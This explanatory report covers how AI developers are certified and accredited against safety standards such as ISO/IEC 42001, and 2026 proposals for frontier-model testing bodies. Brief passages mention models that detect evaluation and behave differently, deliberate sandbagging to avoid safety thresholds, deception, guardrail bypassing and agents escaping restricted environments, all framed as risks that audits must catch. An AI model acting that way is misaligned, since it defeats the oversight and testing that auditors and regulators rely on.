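# Accrediting AI developers against safety standards revised through operator feedback

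## What standards, certification and accreditation are

Accrediting an AI developer means checking the company against a written safety standard and, if it passes, granting it a recognition that the checker can later withdraw. Hospitals, laboratories and organic farms are checked in a similar way, and most of them change slowly between inspections. AI systems change much faster, and a check may mean little if the technology changes before the standard does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it while users change what they do with it.

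Standards also become outdated. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes Manheim and colleagues' view that standards produced today "are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". Both warnings are specialists' judgements, given without any measurement of how quickly an audit or a standard becomes outdated. How much they weaken the case for accreditation depends on how the standard, the audit and the revision process work together.

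### The vocabulary

The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document that is established by consensus, approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A note to the entry adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. This is difficult for AI because consensus takes time and people have little consolidated experience of newly released models.

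Certification is written assurance (a certificate) from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. This definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes many of the best-known standards but does not issue certificates. Certificates are issued by certification bodies, the firms that audit organisations against a standard.

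"Independent" has a technical meaning here. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official glossary of the field, sorts checks by who performs them. A company's check of itself is first-party, even if it uses a consultant whom it controls. A customer's check is second-party. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. Certification requires a third-party check, so an AI developer's own statement that it has followed its safety policy is a "declaration", however thorough the testing behind it.

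PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives two uses of the word "accreditation". In the strict sense, an accreditation body attests that a certifier or tester is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. For example, under the US Department of Agriculture's *Accreditation Policies and Procedures* (2024), the department accredits "certifying agents", which may then issue organic certificates to farms and other operations that comply with the federal rules.

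UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, says in *Accreditation vs Certification* that its role is to "check the checkers". Each accreditation covers only specific activities. A laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens is not thereby accredited to test other samples or look for other antigens. Similarly, a firm that has proven it can audit a company's risk paperwork would still have to show that it could test a model for dangerous capabilities. Accreditation is not compulsory, as ISO points out, so a certificate can come from a body that nobody has checked.

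In the looser sense, the accreditor recognises the organisation that does the work. American hospitals are the familiar example. According to the *Accreditation Process Overview Fact Sheet* from The Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, surveyors usually arrive unannounced, trace the care individual patients received, read documents and interview staff. They score the hospital against specific expectations, and the outcome can be accreditation, accreditation with a follow-up survey, or denial. To stay accredited, a hospital needs a full survey within 36 months of its last one. The American nuclear industry also evaluates its operators directly.

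Both senses of accreditation can apply within one system. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, itself needs approval from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Under rules summarised in a Federal Register notice (2025), a hospital accreditor must reapply at least every six years and show that its requirements are at least as strict as Medicare's. A proposal to "accredit AI companies" may therefore mean recognising the developers, the firms that audit them, or both.

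### Who the operator is in AI

A hospital or a power station has an obvious operator, but in AI at least two kinds of company share the role. The developer trains a model and usually runs it as a service. Brundage and colleagues also count as a developer any company that significantly extends an existing frontier model, for instance by training it further or giving it major new tools. The deployer uses someone else's model, as a bank does when it builds a customer-service assistant on one.

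Developers and deployers see different faults. A developer can inspect the training process, run tests before release and discover, say, that a model gives dangerous instructions when a user phrases the request cleverly, but it may learn very little about the bank that uses the model. Rao and colleagues, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, write that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes information back. The deployer sees the system in use with real customers and may notice that staff have begun to accept its wrong answers without checking them. But the deployer often cannot tell whether the model or its own software is the cause. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports that people who build such software face difficulties including opaque models, poor access to information, and behaviour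 that drifts over time.

Combining information from developers and deployers is difficult. Pratt and Tanjaya, in work that Rao and colleagues review, argue that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. A standards body that heard only from developers would tend to miss faults that appear in a call centre or a clinic but not in testing, while one that heard only from deployers would learn about many faults but few of their causes.

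### The loop from standard to audit and back

An accreditation system that learns from operators runs through six steps, with a different weak point at each.

1. A standards body drafts the requirements. The scheme built around them also needs an owner, responsible for developing and maintaining it, and ISO/IEC allow this to be a government authority, a trade association or even a certification body. A draft can fail by describing last year's systems, or by suiting the owner's members. It can also fail because nobody knows what to ask for. At the NIST workshops of 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies, participants said it was often unclear what to monitor in a working AI system, and how.

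2. An accreditation body authorises the checkers. The organic rules in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, require a certifying agent to have sufficient expertise and enough trained inspectors. Shortage is the obvious danger in AI. The British government, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but described third-party firms as a relatively small portion of it. An accreditation body that lowers the bar to fill the gap gets more auditors and less reason to believe them.

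3. The auditors examine the operator, and the certification body or accreditor then grants, refuses, suspends or withdraws recognition. An audit, as ISO/IEC define it, compares evidence with requirements that exist before the audit starts. An auditor who spots a danger that no clause covers can report it, but has no requirement to hold the company to. Brundage and colleagues add more ordinary failures: the company withholds information, shops around for a lenient auditor, or lets the auditor examine one component in isolation when the risk comes from the way several fit together.

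4. Operators send feedback in the form of incident reports, audit findings, comments and performance data. This step fails when companies stay silent, and also when they report in ways that nobody can compare. Each AI incident database applies its own criteria, according to research that Rao and colleagues survey, and no central body receives the reports. Workshop participants complained that monitoring follows the news, so a fault that no journalist notices may never reach the people who write standards.

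5. The standards body revises the text. In fast-moving markets, PUBLIC found, long reviews delay a scheme, which then goes straight back under review because the market has moved again. There is a second risk, of influence. ISO/IEC call an organisation a "participant" if it only works under a scheme's rules and a "member" if it helps to develop or revise them. Operator feedback makes participants into something closer to members, and their interest in cheap requirements comes in along with their knowledge.

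6. The auditors return and audit against the changed text. Until they do, the revision has altered a document, and perhaps the conduct of companies that read it early, but no auditor has confirmed any change. At the hospital interval of 36 months, an operator that received its survey the week before a new requirement took effect could wait nearly three years for anyone to check it against that requirement.

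The revision cycle runs from the first evidence that a standard needs changing to when auditors apply the changed text. Faster drafting by the standards body shortens only the middle of the cycle. Slow reporting by operators beforehand, or infrequent audits afterwards, can cancel out the time saved.

PUBLIC recommend that schemes hold regular reviews based on feedback from assessors and applicants, but their evidence for this is limited. Their seven-week desk study covered 11 schemes and involved little contact with the people who run them, so it is better evidence of how schemes describe their reviews than of whether the reviews improve anything.

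### Three things a standard can require

How fast a standard goes out of date depends a good deal on the kind of requirement it contains. The definition of a standard covers rules about activities and rules about results, and the AI field has added conditional ones.

A process requirement specifies how an organisation must conduct itself, for example by assessing the risks before each release, making a named person responsible and correcting the faults it finds. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI, consists largely of such requirements. They go out of date slowly, because a requirement to assess risks before each release still applies to models that nobody had imagined when the committee wrote it. However, a company can meet all of them and still release something unsafe. An auditor can establish that the risk meeting took place and that somebody wrote down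 a conclusion, but this does not show that the conclusion was right.

A capability-triggered safeguard has the form "if the model can do this, the developer must have that in place". For example, a rule might require a developer to protect a model against theft, to a stated level, once tests show that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already publish rules of this form for themselves in documents known as safety frameworks. The trigger ties the requirement directly to danger, but it can fail in two ways. A new capability that is missing from the list would not trigger any safeguard. The test may also stop working, since Rao and colleagues note cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary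 use.

The most direct thing a standard can demand is a measured result. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can make certain online services use accredited technology to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse material, where "accredited" means that the technology meets "minimum standards of accuracy". This rule is workable because a tester can run the software on a known set of material and count what it catches and what it wrongly flags. No agreed equivalent exists for general-purpose AI developers. A participant in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". One remark is thin evidence on its own, but Rao and colleagues found the same complaint in the literature they reviewed, that the AI community has not standardised which metrics to collect.

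In an AI standard, the requirements that best survive technical change also give outsiders the least information about how safe the product is, so its writers have to trade one against the other. PUBLIC advises accreditors to prefer principles to prescriptive rules where they can, because principles are more flexible, but grants that rigid third-party schemes give more assurance. A principle also leaves the hard decision to the auditor, and two auditors who read "take appropriate precautions" may well pass different companies.

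### What keeping pace means

A standard keeps pace if its requirements still address the systems in use on the day of the audit, regardless of when it was published. A ten-year-old clause about investigating serious faults may still apply to a new model, while one written last spring may be useless because it names a test that every current model passes. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if the developer never offers it to customers, so "in use" has to include use inside the developer.

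The day of the audit matters because it distinguishes an out-of-date standard from an out-of-date audit. To keep audits current, Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to every finding and letting the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They also propose periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. These measures keep the auditor's knowledge of the company up to date, but they cannot by themselves add a requirement that the standard lacks.

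Suppose a committee wrote its standard for chat assistants, but the company being audited now runs agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each action. The company can still pass or fail a requirement to screen replies for harmful text, but auditors would learn little from the result about what an agent might do with access to the company's servers. A requirement to assess what each system could do with its permissions would still apply to agents, even though the committee had never seen one. Since the same edition could contain both requirements, each clause has to be checked separately to see whether it has kept pace.

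## How written AI standards become certificates today

ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest example of an AI standard that companies can already be certified against. The 51-page first edition is dated 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). National bodies have since reissued it under their own names. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued it unchanged as *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

A company can follow the standard without hiring an auditor. In its guide to the standard, *Spotlight on*, Standards Australia notes that the standard contains only requirements and does not cover certification arrangements. Those arrangements come from accreditation bodies and from other standards written for auditors.

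### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A company that wants a certificate has to meet all the main clauses. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, the company starts by working out which internal and external issues matter, what interested parties need, and whether it is a provider, producer, user or partner of the AI systems. It also decides the scope, meaning which of its activities the management system will cover. The certificate applies only to those activities.

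The company then assesses its AI risks and its systems' impact on such things as safety and fairness, and controls how it runs those systems. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, it must also monitor and measure, conduct internal audits and report the results to management. If it finds a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), it must take corrective action.

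Annex A adds a list of controls, the specific measures a company can take against its risks. Mohandas counts 38 of them under nine objectives and says organisations "may implement" them. The company records its selection in a statement of applicability, which the auditor later uses to see what the company has committed to. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk. The contents page of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) includes safety, security and robustness among the objectives, and the level of automation among the risk sources.

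Suppose users discover that they can talk a model into explaining how to make a poison. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer should have considered such misuse beforehand, chosen controls against it, noticed the failure through its monitoring and corrected it. But the standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail this way before the company must stop offering it. Its requirements cover processes, and most of the evidence that a company has met them will be documents. Standards Australia lists typical examples, including an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, event logs and internal audit reports.

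### Who audits, and who checks the auditors

Two standards govern the certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, applies to certifiers of all management systems, including those for quality, the environment and information security. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) assesses applicants with a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), that reproduces both standards clause by clause.

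Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs university-level education or training, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of experience with AI. Each also needs 24 hours of audit training and recent audit experience, either ten audit days or three management system audits. Together, the audit team must understand machine learning and the client's industry, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

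These qualifications are reasonable for examining how a company handles risk, but they do not include the ability to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The British Standards Institution's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the certification market, and its rules reflect the shortage of experience. An audit team leader should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

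The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not conduct their internal audits or outsource the certification work. An auditor who finds a fault may not suggest the cause or the remedy, since the next audit would then assess the auditor's own advice. The client still pays the certifier and may switch to another. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore requires the certifier to show that financial pressure does not compromise its judgement, and requires a new certifier to obtain enough information before it takes over a certificate.

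Secrecy is a particular problem with AI companies. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything relevant as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well the controls work. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without this material, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. The certifier can therefore refuse to proceed, but it also decides what counts as an adequate audit.

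Next, an accreditation body assesses the certifier. This body is ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and NABCB in India. An applicant to NABCB notes beside each clause which of its documents addresses it, and NABCB's assessors record whether it complies. Accreditors can also watch auditors at work, because certifiers must require their clients to accommodate observers where necessary. After accreditation, Germany's DAkkS checks at regular intervals whether a certifier is still competent within its scope, as it explains in *Surveillance phase*.

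The accreditor ANAB recognised its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the American audit firm Schellman, in 2024, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. ISO published its AI-specific rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, at least six months later, so ANAB must have relied on the general rules, drafts or its own criteria. Accreditors are still adding certifiers, including the advisory firm Aprio, whose accreditation O'Bannon (2026) reported on 30 July in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

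### From the first audit to renewal

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, learn how the company designed its management system and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. They write a report, which the certifier reviews before deciding whether to proceed. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, observe activities and read records.

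Auditors see only a sample, and at the closing meeting they must tell the client that this introduces some uncertainty. The written report must include a similar disclaimer. The length of an audit depends partly on the size of the workforce. In the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the annex on audit time uses the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then various adjustment factors. A small team can train a very capable model, so headcount may be a poor guide to how much there is to examine.

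People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to certify the company. Before granting a certificate, they must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but they need only accept its plan for correcting a minor one. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

The certificate then runs for three years. NABCB's text of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the first surveillance audit within 12 months of the certification decision, at least one in each calendar year, and a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Surveillance* gives the same timetable for its own certification work. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, confirmed in 2019 that certifiers may set a stricter schedule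 than one audit per calendar year, but not a more lenient one. An unforeseen event can push an audit into the start of the next year, but the certifier has to document the reason.

Unlike the first audit, a surveillance audit need not examine the whole system, but it always covers the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its response to earlier nonconformities and any changes since the last visit. An operator under this scheme sees an auditor much more often than an American hospital that waits 36 months for its next survey.

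AI can change a lot in the year between audits. During that time the company must tell its certifier, without delay, about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes, but not new models. A developer that releases a model a month after its audit, using the same release process as before, could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, and the auditors might not look at that release until eleven months later. The certifier may conduct an audit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or respond to a change, but somebody has to tell it about the complaint or change first.

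If a company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate. Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company has not resolved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. When the requirements change, the certifier has to notify its clients and verify that each one complies. After ISO produces a new edition, this verification is the last step in the revision cycle.

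### IBM's certificate for Granite

Granite is a family of open-source language models that IBM builds for business customers. The certificate covers only the AI management system for these models, not all of IBM's work with AI. Schellman conducted the audit, which Gauthier and Leist describe as covering governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards. The process took less than three months, and Schellman found no nonconformities.

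Gauthier and Leist both work for IBM, one of them in product marketing, and outsiders have little to check their account against. The certifier owns the audit report and must keep what it learns about a client confidential unless the client agrees to publication or the law requires it. The announcement does not reveal which controls IBM left out of its statement of applicability or how many records Schellman sampled. "Zero non-conformities" means that the auditors found no failure to meet ISO/IEC 42001 or IBM's own procedures in what they examined.

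One risk, for example, is that Granite will write malicious software on request. An auditor following the rules above could ask whether IBM had identified this risk, which control it had chosen, whether its staff had run the tests they planned, and what they did about any failures. The auditor would not need to send the model any requests. A buyer who reads the certificate therefore learns that IBM has a system for dealing with such risks, but not how often Granite writes malicious software when asked or whether a competitor's model does so less often.

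Gauthier and Leist mention that IBM stress-tests Granite against real-world threats and digitally signs the models, but they present these measures as going beyond what certification requires. The certificate also doesn't cover what other companies do with Granite after its release. Granite's licence allows them to modify it, and users have downloaded the models more than 30 million times. A company that retrains Granite and builds it into a medical service does so outside IBM's management system.

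To prevent misunderstandings, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. But publicity can easily suggest that a product itself is certified. IBM's vice-president for AI models called Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar", although the bar applies to how IBM manages the models.

The same care with scope applies to any certificate a frontier developer announces. Certifiers must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, with exceptions for matters such as security, but they do not have to publish a list of clients. A list of names alone would not show whether a developer's certificate covers a single product or the whole company.

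### Schemes that assess something else

On 14 October 2026, BSI, which already sold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, announced three assessments that focus more on the product itself. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each covers.

One BSI scheme, a pilot, covers biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. Only a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated for the purpose, can issue the certificate that has legal force under the Act. BSI is still waiting for designation, so for now its assessment only helps a company prepare. In March, the Dutch accreditation body recognised the competence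 of the German testing firm DEKRA for the same kinds of system, but DEKRA has not announced designation either. The certifier DQS acknowledges in *ISO 42001 explained* that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself confer compliance with the Act.

In BSI's scheme for large language models, testers run a finished application, such as a customer-service chatbot, and can measure whether its answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language. They test the application with the company's own data, prompts and safeguards in place, so they may catch faults on the deployer's side. The published list of measures doesn't include whether the application helps users with weapons or cyberattacks, the main concerns with frontier models. The customer receives an evaluation of the application's strengths and areas for improvement.

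The remaining BSI scheme assesses how well a company manages the risks of one product. It uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk, and leads to a certificate and a BSI mark.

The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes a programme from the engineering profession, open to individuals and organisations. Its criteria are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These raise ethical questions too broad for a performance test to answer, and they barely address catastrophic misuse.

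| Scheme | Subject of the assessment | Requirements | Assessor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Clauses of the standard and the controls the organisation selects | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance |
| BSI, biometric systems | A high-risk biometric product and its provider's quality system | EU AI Act | BSI | Preparation only, until designation |
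| BSI, language models | A finished application | Measures such as correctness and toxicity | BSI | Evaluation of results |
| BSI, risk management | A product, model or system | NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | BSI | Certificate, report and mark |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Individuals and organisations | Four ethical criteria | IEEE's conformity assessment programme | Certification |
| CREST, AI-enabled testing | Security firms that use AI in their work | Additions to CREST's existing standards | CREST | Accreditation of the firm |
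| CREST, security testing of AI | Security firms that test clients' AI systems | CREST's standard for such testing | CREST | Accreditation of the firm |

Of the schemes in the table, the one run by CREST, a not-for-profit body for the cybersecurity industry, gives operators the most visible part in writing the rules. CREST uses "accreditation" in the looser sense of recognising the firm itself. Its members include penetration testers, who attack a client's systems by agreement to find weaknesses. On 28 July 2026, it opened applications for firms that use AI in this work, as Simpson (2026) announced for CREST. In August it added an accreditation for firms that test AI systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that the tests should cover the whole system around a model, including its memory, its tools and the software it connects to. Applicants must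 hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

CREST developed both sets of requirements with an AI Working Group from the sector. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Tarre that members had asked for the August standard because their clients wanted to know more about their credentials for testing AI. Simpson promises the first accredited firms a chance to help shape how AI assurance develops. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the working group will continue to develop the standards. In ISO/IEC's terms, a chance to shape the rules makes these firms more like "members" of the scheme than "participants", who only work under the rules.

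CREST moved quickly, publishing a survey and a set of principles in March, a charter in June and the first assessable requirements in July. But according to Benson, the feedback behind the August standard was that clients wanted proof of competence. Members were reporting demand for certificates rather than faults that an earlier requirement had failed to catch. They also have a commercial interest in a standard that they can meet and their competitors cannot.

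CREST has some means of enforcement, because the accreditation falls under its existing complaints and disciplinary processes. But the July module is optional, and no firm had passed it when it opened. Benson told Infosecurity Magazine that CREST wanted to launch as soon as it could. Later versions will be more informative about operator feedback, because assessors will have applied the text to real firms by then.

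### The paperwork objection

A sceptic could say that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates attest to paperwork. The company writes its own policy, assesses its own risks and chooses its own controls, and auditors check a sample of records to see whether it did what it promised. A developer that promises little and keeps tidy records should therefore do well. On this view, Granite's clean audit is good evidence about how IBM is administered but reveals little about Granite itself.

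Defenders of management systems reply that the standard requires a company to keep looking for and correcting its own faults between audits. This could be especially valuable in AI, where nobody can list every failure in advance. A company that investigates complaints and analyses their causes can find failures that the writers of a fixed test didn't think of.

The audit rules partly support this reply. When a certifier finds a nonconformity, the client has to analyse the cause, and the certifier has to verify that the correction worked. The certifier also cannot limit its yearly visits to files. In 2022, European Accreditation was asked about a surveillance audit that covered only documents and records. It cited the clause that requires every such audit to include continuing operational control, meaning how the company runs its work. The question concerned quality certificates for firms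 that maintain lifts, but the clause also applies to AI management systems. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors must also make sure that the client has identified the controls needed for its risks, so a company cannot leave an awkward risk out of its plans and expect to pass.

The reply is convincing for faults that the company or its auditors would recognise, but much weaker for new ones. A developer that has never tested whether its agents can break out of their restricted environment has no failed tests on record and therefore nothing to correct. An auditor could object that the risk assessment is incomplete, but only if the auditor knows that such escapes are possible and thinks them likely enough to matter. Someone with a background in information security and one year of experience with AI may not be able to make that judgement. Better auditors would reduce this problem, and so would agreed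 tests that every developer had to run.

Even when the system works as its defenders hope, the lessons from an audit may stay inside the company. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to keep what they learn about clients confidential, and neither it nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to pass their findings, even with names removed, to the committee that writes ISO/IEC 42001. ISO invites comments on ISO/IEC 42006 through national standards bodies, so auditors can report gaps in the requirements there. But if twenty auditors see the same gap at twenty companies and none reports it, the gap will remain in the standard even if every company corrects the fault.

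## Proposals and laws for accrediting frontier AI developers

Several of the plans that company leaders and researchers published in 2026 would require outsiders to test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Under the stricter plans, a model that failed would stay off the market. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can pass a developer without sending its model any requests.

### Hassabis's standards body

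On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. His own company would have to submit its models to this body. His example is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator.

The body would write assessment protocols and run tests involving national security with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Industry would provide most of the funding. The board proposed in the essay would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on an interview with Hassabis, adds that independent members would hold the majority.

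The body would first set thresholds on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). A model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to bypass its safety guardrails. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

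"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over its model two days before launch, and testers could learn very little in that time. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide that the protocol had proved itself, or on what evidence, although the protocol would become mandatory only after that decision. Until then, a lab that failed or skipped the review would risk only its reputation.

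The scheme would approve or refuse individual models, but a company would earn the title "Frontier Lab" by building a capable model, whether or not it handled the model safely. Hassabis expects the title to carry prestige. Frontier Labs would be encouraged, but not required, to publish technical details, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

The proposal's strongest part is its plan for revising the tests. The body would renew them "perhaps quarterly to start" and drop any that had become outdated or that every strong model could pass. ISO/IEC 42001, by comparison, is still in its 2023 edition. The body would at first develop the tests in consultation with the labs, but later it should write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Operator feedback would have a large influence on the early tests and deliberately less on the later ones. The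 labs would also work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. Hassabis gives no such role to the businesses that deploy the models, so the body would hear about their problems only through the labs.

Quarterly renewal may not help with models that have already passed. If the body approves a model in January and adds a test for a newly discovered danger in April, the essay contains no rule for recalling the model. A review before release would also miss any model that a developer uses only internally.

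### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published a stricter plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Amodei wants the government to have this power from the first day, while Hassabis would start with voluntary review, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

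Amodei would accept testing by either his proposed agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The second approach, known as "regulatory markets", would be accreditation in the strict sense. In either case, the government would decide whether a model could be released to the public. According to Axios, the two lab chiefs differ mainly on who should hold this authority.

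They also differ on which models to test. One option is a threshold for computing power, which a developer can calculate in advance and an inspector can check. But as training methods improve, a model below the threshold may become as dangerous as an older one above it. Benchmarks track ability more closely, but Brundage and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms and so avoids triggering a safety threshold. The prestige that Hassabis promises would give companies some reason to want a high score, but a company in a hurry to launch might prefer a low score that avoids the review.

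Amodei gives no timetable for revising the tests, but he explains how evidence from developers should change the law. In 2023 and 2024 the risks were too vague for precise rules, so Anthropic came to favour laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Legislators could then use this evidence to write narrower, binding rules. This is a form of operator feedback, but it is only as fast as the legislature, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act.

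His plan could share some of that slowness. It allows a model to be blocked only for the four named risks and calls for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. An agency could presumably improve its test for biological weapons on its own, but if a fifth kind of danger appeared, Congress would probably have to add it to the list. The limit protects developers from government overreach but slows the response to unforeseen dangers.

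Both plans also appeal to the companies commercially, because a published test is easier to plan for than an unexpected order. Axios reports that in June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. This commercial interest may help explain why rivals supported the proposals so quickly, though it doesn't make the proposals bad.

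### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A week after the essay, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described growing support for Hassabis's idea. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

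*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the planned name and notes that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards first. This history comes second-hand, from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

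The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and specify how labs should carry out their existing promises. It would also run a qualification system for independent auditors and audit firms. It would therefore write the standard, receive some of the operator feedback and accredit the auditors, three jobs that separate organisations do under ISO/IEC 42001. Combining them could get lessons from incidents to the drafters faster, but no higher body would be responsible for noticing if the authority approved a poor auditor or wrote a weak rule.

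In September the working group had still not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, though some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Membership was also unsettled. 李 mentions no penalty for a lab that breaks the rules and no schedule for revising them.

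The authority appears not to have launched by early December 2026. OpenAI's September statement confirmed only that work was under way. On 3 December all three companies attended a White House meeting about audits and internal controls, but CNA's report on the meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, does not mention the authority.

### Accrediting the people who audit AI

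Outside testers are useful only if someone can tell good ones from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors that would start by accrediting individuals. The basic tier would certify that an auditor understands AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then add endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or capability evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006 has no equivalent of the capability evaluation endorsement.

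A firm could gain accreditation through its qualified staff and quality management, and governments could require accreditation when they buy AI. People without credentials could still do limited audit work, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues allow this because there are so few auditors, and for the same reason they want to train graduate students and academics who already have many of the technical skills.

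The proposal would place an "auditor of auditors" above the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The new body would set standards for AI auditors and inspect their work, for example by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the audit. It could fine an auditor, withdraw its accreditation or refer a serious case for enforcement.

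Repeating audits in this way would measure how often auditors agree, even where nobody agrees on how to measure a developer's safety. If auditors often reach different conclusions from the same evidence, either some of them are incompetent or the standard is too vague, and the body would know it had a problem to fix. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two auditors with the same training may overlook the same danger.

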